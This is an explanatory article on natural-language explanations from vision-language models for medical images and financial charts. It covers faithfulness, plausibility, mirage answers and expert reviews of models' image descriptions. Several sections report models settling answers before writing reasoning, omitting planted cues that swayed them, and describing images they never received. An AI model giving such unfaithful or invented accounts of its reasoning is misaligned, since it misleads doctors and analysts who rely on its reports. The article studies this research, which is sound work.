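# Natural-language explanations for visual question answering in medicine and finance

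## Visual question answering and explanations in words

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about a given image. Early datasets paired everyday photographs with questions like "Is this a healthy meal?", while newer ones use X-rays, pathology slides and company charts. Most current systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. They can also write explanations that justify their answers. This is a large part of their appeal where mistakes have serious consequences, since a radiologist or an analyst who can read the reasons should be better able to decide whether to accept an answer. Whether an explanation helps with that decision depends on how it is produced and what the reader needs it for.

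*VinDr-CXR-VQA* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model, before and after further training on the paper's dataset. In one example, both versions were asked of a chest X-ray, "Where is the consolidation?" Consolidation is a region of lung in which fluid or other material has replaced the air, and it appears as a pale patch on the film. Both versions placed it in the left lower lobe and explained that the area was denser than it should be, which suggests fluid in the air spaces. Each also had to draw a box around the finding. The further-trained model's box overlapped the one experts had drawn, and the shared area was 48% of the total area the two boxes covered. The original model's box was entirely above the experts' box and did not touch it. The explanations were so similar that a reader who had only the words could not have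 told which model had drawn its box in the wrong place.

In finance the image is usually a chart. In *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking whether trading volume confirms a moving-average crossover. A moving average is the mean price over a fixed number of past days. When a short-run average crosses a long-run one, traders may read it as a change of trend, and they take the signal more seriously if trading was heavy at the time. To answer, a model has to find the crossing, read its date, find the same date in the volume panel and compare that bar with the earlier ones. An error at any step carries through to the answer, and a bare "yes" doesn't reveal it. Zhang and colleagues' model, Fin-Thinker, answered 53.2% of 1,200 chart questions correctly. Only 43.1% of its answers were correct with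 all the required evidence traceable to the chart or to recorded calculations, according to the language model that checked them, which means about one in five correct answers lacked full support.

Chart questions also combine reading printed values with measuring against an axis. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on CFMME* (2026) lists numerical values, axis scales and legends among the things a model must extract. Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *FinChart-Bench*, found that leading models of that year did fairly well on calculations when the chart printed each number beside its bar or point, but poorly when they had to line up the top of a bar with the axis. An explanation that cites a revenue figure doesn't show whether the model read the figure from a label or estimated it from the axis.

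### From image and question to text

A vision-language model first turns the image into a form that a language model can process. *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training* (Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues, 2022) uses a model called OFA. In OFA, an image network converts patches of the picture into tokens, which are lists of numbers, and a separate step splits the question into word fragments and converts those into tokens too. One network then processes all the tokens together. Other designs compress the image more heavily. For example, *MedXplain-VQA* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for pathology slides that passes the image's content to the language model in 32 "query tokens".

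The language part then writes the output one token at a time. If $I$ is the image, $q$ the question and $w_1, \dots, w_T$ the output, the model assigns the whole text the probability

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid I,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, I, q).$$

When developers train a model on example explanations, they usually adjust it to raise the probability it assigns to those explanations. The training objective has a term for every word of the reference explanation but none for the computation that led to the answer. It therefore rewards the model for writing what people write when they justify answers of that kind.

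A visual question answering model can answer correctly without using the image. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, give the example of a banana. A model that has learned from many questions about bananas can answer "yellow" without regard to the picture. It will score well when the bananas are yellow, but it will be wrong when shown a ripe black one.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

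The formula does not fix the order of the answer and the explanation, and researchers have tried three arrangements. The oldest keeps the two separate. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model of this type, PJ-X (for "Pointing and Justification"), and the dataset it needed, VQA-X. The dataset contains 41,817 human-written explanations, averaging under nine words, for 32,886 question-answer pairs. To avoid questions like the colour of a banana, where there is little to explain, Park and colleagues favoured questions that annotators thought a person had to be at least nine years old to answer. They also included pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers, since these show whether an explanation depends on the image or only on the type of question.

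PJ-X uses two models. The first combines the image and the question and picks one of the 3,000 most frequent answers. The second takes the image, the question and that answer, computes a 14-by-14 grid of weights that marks the relevant part of the image, and writes a sentence explaining the answer. When asked whether a meal is healthy, PJ-X answers "yes" for a table with vegetables on it and explains that the meal contains a variety of vegetables. For a hot dog, it answers "no" and gives the hot dog and its toppings as the reason.

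Park and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which are meant to reflect a network's inner workings, from justifications, which set out the visual evidence for a decision. They classed PJ-X's explanations as justifications, and its behaviour on wrong answers is consistent with this. In one case, the answering model mistook an activity for vacuuming, and the explanation model marked a vacuum-like object and wrote a sentence supporting that answer.

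A model's explanations can still help people judge whether its answer is right. In a further test in *Multimodal Explanations*, people saw an image, a question and the correct answer, and had to guess whether the model had answered correctly. They were right 57.5% of the time without explanations and 70.0% of the time with PJ-X's sentences and image markings, where guessing would give 50%. But because they knew the correct answer, an explanation that supported a different one revealed the error. The test therefore shows that PJ-X's explanations match its answers, but not whether they match the process behind those answers. A doctor who does not yet know the diagnosis would also have no correct answer to compare the explanation with.

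Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, applied the two-stage design to medicine. Explanations by radiologists are expensive, so they extracted existing ones from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 227,827 radiology reports. They used phrases such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for" to find sentences in which a radiologist justifies a diagnosis. A program then identified the findings in each sentence, and twelve rules determined which finding was the diagnosis and which the evidence. For example, if a sentence mentions consolidation and pneumonia, the consolidation counts as evidence for the pneumonia. The resulting dataset, MIMIC-NLE, contains 38,003 pairs of an X-ray and an explanation. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and found 92 correct. *WeNLEX* (2026) still describes it as the only dataset of its kind for chest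 X-ray classification that its authors know of.

In the model that goes with the dataset, an image classifier $M_T$ takes an X-ray $x$ and returns a prediction $Y$, which rates each of ten findings as negative, uncertain or positive. For every diagnosis $p_j$ that comes out uncertain or positive, a text generator $M_E$ writes an explanation

$$e_j = M_E(x_{\mathrm{REP}}, Y, p_j),$$

where $x_{\mathrm{REP}}$ is the classifier's internal representation of the image. The label thus comes first, and the explanation depends on it. The two parts are less separate than this suggests, because during training the errors of the text generator also adjust the classifier. Kayser and colleagues hoped that this would push the classifier towards representations that contain the right reasons.

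During training, however, the generator receives only true labels as input. When the classifier wrongly reports pneumonia, the generator will therefore probably write the kind of sentence a radiologist writes about a real pneumonia. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) later tested how explanations from a model of this design affected the judgement of 85 doctors and medical students.

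The explanations were of modest quality. A clinician rated explanations for 50 X-rays from 1 to 5 without knowing their origin, and gave the radiologists' own sentences an average of 3.20 and those of the best of three models 2.90. The radiologists' sentences scored low mainly because the clinician disagreed with them, sometimes for lack of the patient's history. One model, TieNet, did best on an automatic check of whether the explanation cites the right evidence, but the clinician rated it lowest. Kayser and colleagues suspected that it had learned to mention lung opacity, a general term for a pale area, almost everywhere. This would raise its automatic score, since *WeNLEX* reports that about 77% of MIMIC-NLE explanations cite lung opacity.

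### Generating both together, or reasoning first

Sammani and colleagues objected that, in the two-stage design, the separate explanation model has no connection to the reasoning behind the answer. Their alternative, NLX-GPT, uses one image encoder and one text decoder to generate the answer and explanation as a single string. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), which compares NLX-GPT with PJ-X, describes the string's pattern as "the answer is X because Y". Sammani and colleagues concluded that this design makes the explanation part of the process that produces the answer, and they called the model faithful.

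That conclusion is too quick. With $a$ for the answer and $e$ for the explanation, a decoder that writes from left to right computes

$$p(a,e \mid I,q)=p(a \mid I,q)\;p(e \mid a,I,q).$$

The decoder has already generated the answer when it reaches "because". PJ-X also produces the answer before the explanation, but it uses two networks instead of one. Using a single network makes it possible, but not certain, that the same internal features drive both the answer and the explanation.

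Joint generation improved the prose of explanations. Plüster and colleagues trained OFA to write answers and explanations joined by the word "because", then asked people whether the explanations justified the answers. On VQA-X, the model's explanations scored 89.5 out of 100 and the human-written ones 89.9, and in a direct comparison the raters preferred the model's. However, the raters saw only cases that the model had answered correctly, and their ratings measure how convincing an explanation is, not how the model produced it.

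The third arrangement turns the order around. *Uni-NLX* (2023) cites Multimodal-CoT as a model that writes its rationale before the answer, as a step towards inferring it. Step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer goes by the name of chain of thought, and most current general-purpose models produce one. The probability now splits the other way:

$$p(e,a \mid I,q)=p(e \mid I,q)\;p(a \mid e,I,q).$$

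When a model writes its explanation before its answer, the explanation becomes part of the input from which it computes the answer. The explanation can therefore influence the answer, which one written afterwards cannot, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does in a given case. Fin-Thinker also writes and runs code between its reasoning steps to crop the chart or compute a value, and both the code and its output are kept in the record for inspection.

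Readers cannot tell from an explanation's text the order in which a system produced it. In MedXplain-VQA, a first model gives a short answer, and a second stage then lays out six steps from visual observation to clinical conclusion. The final language model receives the first answer and these steps. The resulting explanation reads as if the steps led to the diagnosis, although the system had a candidate diagnosis before it took the first step.

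Reference explanations can have a similar origin. For *VinDr-CXR-VQA*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received each X-ray with the correct finding and its location, and wrote 150 to 250 words of clinical reasoning. Two radiologists reviewed 100 of the 17,597 items. In *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the task is to choose one of four answers about a chest X-ray and explain the choice. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference explanations from radiology reports, without the images. These explanations may well be medically sound, but none of them records how anyone got from the image to the answer.

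### What an explanation can get right or wrong

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often confusing the faithfulness of an explanation with its plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the answer, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judges can assess only plausibility, because anyone who knew how the model had reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a useful test should measure how faithful it is, and for which inputs.

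An explanation's plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson to accept an explanation whose flawed reasoning a doctor would notice.

*Fool Me Once?* distinguishes a third property, explanation correctness, which is whether the statements in an explanation are true of the image and the subject matter. Experts can judge this, and three radiologists did so in that study on a seven-point scale. The last property is visual grounding, which means that an answer or statement depends on what the image shows. Some researchers use "grounding" for a box drawn on the image or for evidence that can be traced to a chart, but a model can draw a box from learned patterns without relying on the image. Dependence is a stricter requirement, and testing it requires questions that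 cannot be answered from the text alone. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) sets apart 1,976 yes-or-no questions of this kind.

An explanation can be correct without being faithful. Suppose a model answers the consolidation question with "in the left lower lobe" and adds that the area there is abnormally dense. This is true, but the model would have written the same for a blank image, because the left lower lobe was the most common answer in its training data. The explanation describes the X-ray accurately, but the density it mentions played no part in producing the answer.

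Suppose instead that a patient has clear lungs, but a fold of skin casts a pale band across the lower left of the film. The model's answer depends on that band, and its explanation says that fluid makes the area dense. The explanation is wrong, since there is no fluid, but it is faithful about which area the answer depends on, so it leads the radiologist to the source of the error. The original MedGemma's answer, which had sensible words but a misplaced box, doesn't fit neatly into either case. Its sentence may have been right by luck, and nothing in the output can show whether it was.

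### Trust and the uses of an explanation

A system is trustworthy to the extent that relying on it is warranted. An explanation can increase users' trust in a system without making the system more trustworthy. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer makes the error harder to spot and encourages over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong.

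How much faithfulness matters depends on what the user wants to do. *Fool Me Once?* cites earlier research in which clinicians wanted explanations to help them justify their own decisions given a model's prediction, and it measures an explanation's usefulness by whether it helps them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues, in *VinDr-CXR-VQA*, stress that radiologists need to know where a finding lies as well as what it is. Analysts similarly need to see whether the model used the right line, date and calculation. In *FinMME*, Luo, Kou and colleagues (2025) deduct points for wrong selections on financial chart questions because the sector has a low tolerance for error.

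A correct and specific explanation is often useful even if it is unfaithful. A radiologist who reads that there is a dense area behind the heart can look there. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating explanations in roughly this way, as arguments for a human to examine, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. These positions are in tension, and they are easiest to reconcile when the user can check every statement. The people who most need help, such as a junior doctor alone on a night shift, are the least able to do so.

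An explanation must be faithful if someone wants to know how the model will behave on the next case, or whether it relied on something it should have ignored. An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions as a result, even though every explanation misreported what the system had relied on.

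## Why a stated reason can differ from the computation

Nothing in how a vision-language model computes or learns guarantees that its explanation matches the computation that produced its answer. Whether they match depends partly on how they are causally connected and partly on what training rewards.

### Three causal structures

In PJ-X, the answer causes the explanation, because the explanation model would write a different sentence if given a different answer. But someone who knew nothing about the answering model could have written the same sentence, so it is a mistake to read it as a report of how that model reached its answer.

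When a model reasons before it answers, the written reasoning can cause the answer, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. This is called mediation. When this happens, a doctor who finds a false step has found a fault in the actual basis for the answer. But when the question is about an image, the reasoning opens with a statement such as "the left lower lobe is dense", and the text doesn't show whether the model got this from the image or from what is usual for such questions.

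A hidden factor inside the model can also cause both the answer and the explanation. Suppose an X-ray carries a marker showing that it came from a portable machine, which hospitals use for their sickest patients. The marker might make the model more likely to answer "pneumonia" and to write about consolidation. The answer and explanation would then agree across many X-rays, although neither caused the other and the explanation never mentions the marker. If the hidden factor is instead the model's internal response to a real pale patch, the causal structure is the same, but the explanation is faithful because it names that factor.

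All three structures can produce the same text. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) points out that causal models with different structures can fit the same observations but respond differently to interventions. Changing one part and observing the rest can therefore tell them apart. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) did this with text-only problems in *Correlation or Causation*. When they replaced GPT-4's written reasoning with random reasoning, its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% at multiplication, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% at addition. A wrong suggestion in the question cut its accuracy at addition to 82.6% but did not reduce it at multiplication. GPT-4 thus relied on its written steps for multiplication and hardly at all for addition. Fu and colleagues expect most real behaviour to be a mixture of structures, since each token can depend on all the tokens before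 it.

A model can settle on an answer before it writes the reasoning that appears to lead there. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five small language models on four tasks with two possible answers. They used a simple linear probe to predict each model's final answer from its internal activations just before the first word of reasoning. The probe scored above 0.9 in most cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored lower, between 0.69 and 0.88, on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and the reasoning could change to support the new one. In one case, a model justified its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

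In the same experiments, the probe predicted the models' answers on an anachronism-spotting task almost perfectly, so their answers were apparently fixed before they wrote their reasoning. Yet when Cox and colleagues substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of the answers tested. Substituting wrong reasoning can therefore show that the text can override an answer, but not that it produced the original one.

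### The small cost of ignoring the image

For questions about images, ordinary training leaves room for an answer to come from something other than the visual evidence. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, derive how much a model loses by ignoring the image altogether. Let $V$ be the image, $Q$ the question and $A$ the correct answer, drawn at random from the training data. Training minimizes the average of $-\log p_\theta(A\mid Q,V)$, where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. If $c$ is whatever the model conditions on, $p$ the true distribution of answers given $c$, and $r$ the model's distribution, the expected loss is

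$$\mathbb{E}[-\log r(A)] = H\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,r\big).$$

The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once $c$ is known. The KL term is the extra cost of a wrong distribution; it is never negative, and it is zero when $r=p$. A model that uses the image can therefore get its loss down to $H(A\mid Q,V)$, while the best model that ignores the image reaches $H(A\mid Q)$. The difference is

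$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q),$$

where $I$ now stands for mutual information. The loss saved by using the image is exactly the information the image carries about the answer once the question is known.

Take a yes/no question to which 90% of the answers are "no". A model that ignores the image does best to assign "no" a probability of 0.9 every time. Its average loss in bits is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47.$$

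When 90% of the correct answers are "no", a model that ignores the image and always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, although it misses every positive case. A model that reads every image perfectly has a loss of zero, so using the image can lower the loss by at most 0.47 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. If even a good reader of the image could only be 97% sure, the reduction would shrink to about 0.27 bits.

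Training on explanations changes this calculation. With $E$ for the explanation, the chain rule for information gives the total saving as

$$I(A,E;V\mid Q)=I(A;V\mid Q)+I(E;V\mid Q,A).$$

The added term measures how much information the image gives about the wording of the explanation once the question and answer are known. It is large if the reference explanations describe each image in detail and small if they are formulaic, as many in MIMIC-NLE are. Even when the term is large, it only rewards the model for using the image to write the explanation. If the model gives its answer before the explanation, the reward for using the image to choose the answer is still $I(A;V\mid Q)$.

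The argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. Ahmed and colleagues asked five models questions with and without the images. On scanned documents, the models' average accuracy rose from 12% without the image to 89% with it. On one set of chest X-ray questions it rose from 31% to 67%, and on the multiple-choice questions of ReXVQA only from 61% to 74%. These gains suggest that ignoring the image lowers a model's accuracy far more for an invoice than for an X-ray, though they are not estimates of mutual information.

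The proof concerns the lowest losses that models could reach, and it doesn't show that training produces a model that ignores the image. Whenever the image carries any information about the answer, the model with the lowest loss uses it. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the visual part receives little signal to learn from during training because the language part, already heavily trained on text, starts out so close to its best performance.

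Their other result concerns questions that arrive without a usable image. In ordinary training data, every question comes with an image it is about. The loss therefore never depends on what the model does when the image is missing or unrelated, and two models with identical losses can behave quite differently in those cases. To say what a model will actually do, Ahmed and colleagues add an assumption, which is that it averages over the images that usually accompany such a question:

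$$p_\theta(a\mid q,\text{no image})=\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid q)\;p_\theta(a\mid q,v).$$

The sum runs over possible images $v$, and the weight $\pi(v\mid q)$ is how likely training has made image $v$ for question $q$. If one kind of image dominates the sum, the model answers roughly as it would for that image. This produces a mirage answer, which describes an image the model was never given and shows no sign of doubt. For instance, when given a blank image and asked where the colon was most prominent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that it was in the upper right quadrant. Images tend to enter datasets because they show something noteworthy, so the image that dominates the sum is likely to contain an abnormality.

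A model that gives mirage answers may still use real images, and it can write the same kind of explanation with or without one. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on matching images alone, its accuracy on real images rose from 49% to 56%, but it answered almost every question about a blank or wrong image as if the image matched the question.

### Rival criteria of faithfulness

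Researchers use several criteria to test whether an explanation matches the computation. One is that the explanation should name the factors that affected the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) finds the concepts in a question that most affect a model's answer and checks whether the explanation mentions them. A narrower version adds a cue to the input, such as a note that a professor favours option B, and checks whether the explanation acknowledges it. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) chose this version for vision-language models because they thought it made the fewest assumptions.

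Another criterion is prediction: a faithful explanation should help an observer foresee what the model will do when the input changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave five predictor models a question, another model's answer to it, and a similar question that differed in one or two details, such as a patient's age. The predictors guessed the other model's new answer with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

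$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, for example, the score is 6/30, or 20%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% for 18 models answering text questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations from other models that gave the same answer helped less, which suggests that a model's own explanation contains information specific to that model. But in 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. Balasubramanian and colleagues object that this criterion assumes the model is consistent. A model might truthfully explain one answer and then apply a different rule to a similar case.

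Other researchers require that the answer depend causally on the written reasoning, and test this by deleting or altering the text. Balasubramanian and colleagues object that a hidden variable may influence both the reasoning and the answer, and that altered reasoning is unlike anything the model would normally process. Another criterion is whether the explanation agrees with an attribution method, which scores how much each part of the input affected the output. For images, these scores are often shown as a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that mattered most. But the attribution may itself be unfaithful, and then agreement with it proves little.

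The same explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted cues in text questions and kept the cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer. In every setting, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful when judged by whether they acknowledged the cue. Replacing those same explanations with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so they were faithful when judged by whether the answers depended on them. Both results can hold because a cue can steer the reasoning that leads to an answer without appearing in the text. Zaman and Srivastava call such an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful, but this distinction may not help a radiologist if the explanation omits the real reason for the diagnosis.

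Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace conflicts among these criteria to a gap in the concept of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to be accurate about the model but doesn't specify what the explanation means. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from two pale patches, one in each lung, either of which would have been enough, and an explanation highlights only the left patch. The highlight is accurate if it means that the left patch is enough for the diagnosis, because the model gives the same answer when everything else is hidden. It is wrong if it means that the diagnosis depends on the left patch, because the model still answers "pneumonia" when that patch is hidden. These tests are known as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, respectively, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with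 Varied Explanations* (2026) treats them as two aspects of one property.

In this view, a better measuring instrument wouldn't settle the disagreement, because an evaluator still has to decide what the explanation claims, which changed inputs bear on that claim and how to combine the results. The evaluator also has to justify those decisions by how the explanation is used, as Shanklin and colleagues try to do for notices of credit denial. Their analysis covers highlighted features and selected passages. Free text is probably harder to evaluate, since "the left lower lobe is dense, which suggests fluid" could be a claim about the patient, about what the model relied on or about a step in its computation.

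The choice of metric also has practical effects. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) used two faithfulness metrics to choose example explanations for prompts. It found that the metrics often selected different explanations, and that this affected how much the examples helped. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) compares metrics by using deliberately edited models to count how often each metric ranks a known faithful explanation above a known unfaithful one. This test can reveal a poor metric, but it cannot determine which kind of faithfulness a hospital or a bank needs.

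### When a reader can check the explanation

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that belief in a model's output is justified by the model's record of tracking the world, whatever its internal workings. A doctor deciding about one patient may therefore care more about whether the answer is right than about how the model reached it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, conclude that for a single decision an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. In their example, a system draws a path through a maze, and anyone can check the path by following it, however the system found it.

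Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments in which people made decisions with a model's advice and explanations. In the five where the explanation let people verify the model's answer, people and model together did better than either alone. That happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did just as well with the model's answer and confidence score and no explanation. Fok and Weld developed their theory to make sense of these experiments, so the pattern is not an independent test of it.

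For images, the reply works best when the explanation points to something visible that settles the question. If a model reports revenue of 4.2 million and cites the number printed above the 2023 bar, the analyst can check the chart. If the question is which of three years had the highest revenue, the analyst has to compare all three bars, so an explanation that cites only one is not enough. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes with several exits, where showing that one route is the shortest requires showing the routes to every exit.

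A reader can often check only part of an explanation against a medical image. A radiologist can confirm that an area is pale, but may not be able to tell from the image whether the cause is infection, fluid or a fold of skin. Negative answers are harder to check, because verifying that an X-ray shows no fracture requires searching the whole film, which is the work the model was supposed to save. When the answer is a prediction that depends on facts outside the image, such as how a disease will progress, no explanation of the image can settle whether it is correct.

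The reader must also be looking at the image the model received. Ahmed and colleagues mention that a model can answer about the wrong picture when a scan is misrouted or a screenshot is out of date. If a hospital's software sends the model another patient's X-ray, the explanation may still fit the correct X-ray on the radiologist's screen because the finding is common.

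## Expert review of what the explanations say

A specialist with the official solution can check many of an explanation's claims about an image. Several research groups have had specialists do this for exam questions, much as three radiologists did for the explanations in *Fool Me Once?*. These reviews measure explanation correctness and, unlike a count of right answers, can show whether a model went wrong in describing the image or in applying medical knowledge to that description.

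### Right answers with flawed rationales

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each question has a medical picture and five answer options. They prompted GPT-4V to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and reason step by step to an answer, each in a separate section. Nine physicians first answered the questions in their own specialties. They then read GPT-4V's three sections next to the journal's answer and explanation, and graded each section as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

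GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 77.8% when they could not look anything up and 95.2% when they could. But GPT-4V gave a flawed rationale for 35.5% of its correct answers. Its image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, its reasoning in 12.4% and its recalled knowledge in 8.9%. In one case GPT-4V counted three CT images where there were two. In another it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognize that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease.

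When GPT-4V gave a wrong description but the right answer, the error may have been peripheral, like the miscount, or GPT-4V may have got the answer from something else, such as the patient's history. The grades don't distinguish these cases. The grades for reasoning were also not independent of the answer, since the guideline described "incorrect" reasoning as leading to an incorrect conclusion. Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' own reasoning, so the 35.5% can't be compared with a human figure.

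Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, instead examined the explanations GPT-4V gave for its wrong answers. They gave it 150 image questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for the US medical licensing exams, and it got 55 wrong. A doctor, a nurse and a medical student checked the explanations for those 55. Of these, 42 contained a misreading of the image, 25 a reasoning error and 10 made-up information, with some containing more than one fault. When GPT-4V was also given AMBOSS's hints, which are typically short descriptions of the image, its accuracy rose from 63% to 86%. This supports the reviewers' view that reading the image was the main problem, but the hints may have helped in other ways too, because experts wrote them to guide students to the answer.

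The same three people compared GPT-4V's explanations with those from AMBOSS without knowing which was which. Where GPT-4V had answered correctly, they had no preference in 61 cases, preferred AMBOSS in 19 and preferred GPT-4V in 15. Yang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V's explanations of correct answers were nearly as good as the experts'. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' findings, because a preference reflects how plausible an explanation seems more than whether it is correct.

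### Grading one statement at a time

A single grade for a whole section hides how many of its statements are false. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, therefore split each chain of thought into steps. Perception steps report something in the image, while reasoning steps build on earlier statements. Only perception steps can be checked against the image, and the score is the share of them that the image does not support:

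$$\mathrm{UPR}=\frac{\text{unsupported perception steps}}{\text{all perception steps}}.$$

This score measures whether an explanation is correct, because a perception step passes if it is true of the image, although Uppaal and colleagues call it a measure of visual faithfulness.

Claude 4 Sonnet judged the perception steps of ThinkLite-VL, a small reasoning model, on three sets of general, non-medical images. The share of unsupported steps was 8.4%, 13.4% and 22.0%, and the model's accuracy on the same sets was 35.0%, 78.7% and 55.3%. ThinkLite-VL therefore described the images most reliably on the first set, where its answers were least accurate. Among four models compared on that set, the most accurate also had the highest share of unsupported steps. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but accuracy was a poor guide to how well these models described the images.

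Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, graded steps on much harder material. Their test cases come from Eurorad, a database of radiology teaching cases, and average about eight images each, often from several kinds of scan. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, choosing the right diagnosis from five options in 57.2% of cases. Two medical experts graded 202 steps from 50 cases and found 44 of them wrong. Thirty-four of the errors came from missing or misreading something in the images, and the other 10 were errors in reasoning.

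According to the paper's summary, over 70% of errors come from reading images and combining views. That fits the experts' sample (77%) better than a larger set graded by GPT-5, which attributed 64% of 1,509 wrong steps to the images. GPT-5 could give a step several labels, and it also marked 39% as reasoning errors and 24% as medical knowledge errors, a type the experts rarely found.

Yao and colleagues also gave the models the Eurorad experts' written summary of the images. Accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points for all four models tested, nearly doubling GPT-5's score. This gain may overstate how poorly the models read images, since whoever wrote the summary presumably knew the diagnosis. When the models instead wrote their own descriptions and used them as additional input, all four did worse, and GPT-5 lost between 7 and 9.5 points. A model's written description gives a doctor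 something to check, but the model can also base its answer on a misreading in that description.

### How error rates have moved

The clearest evidence that explanations have improved comes from a research group that has had radiologists rate successive models' explanations for questions from Japan's diagnostic radiology board examination, without knowing which model wrote them. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) used 92 questions and a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo, first released in 2023, received a median of 2 from both raters. Two models from early 2025 scored higher, with medians of 4 and 4.5 for OpenAI's o3 and 4 and 5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the full set of questions, o3 was slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro (72% against 70%), but Gemini's explanations tended to get higher ratings.

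In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists rated responses to the following year's exam, scoring the description of the image separately from the overall response. The table covers 94 questions, and a poor description is one with an average rating of 2.5 or lower.

| Model | Released | Correct answers | Poor descriptions | Poor descriptions with an invented lesion |
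|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 74% | 35 | 15 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 80% | 34 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80% | 27 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 88% | 13 | 7 |

Over eight months, the share of poor image descriptions fell from 37% with Google's older Gemini model to 14% with its newer one. GPT-5.1 answered more questions correctly than the older Gemini but described images about as badly. This may be partly because the prompt asked for a brief explanation. Miki and colleagues think a different prompt could have improved some of GPT-5.1's ratings.

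The models also continued to give right answers with flawed descriptions. One question showed an ovarian cyst in a pregnant woman, with a nodule on the cyst's wall that looked like cancer. All four models correctly diagnosed a benign cyst, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side of the body.

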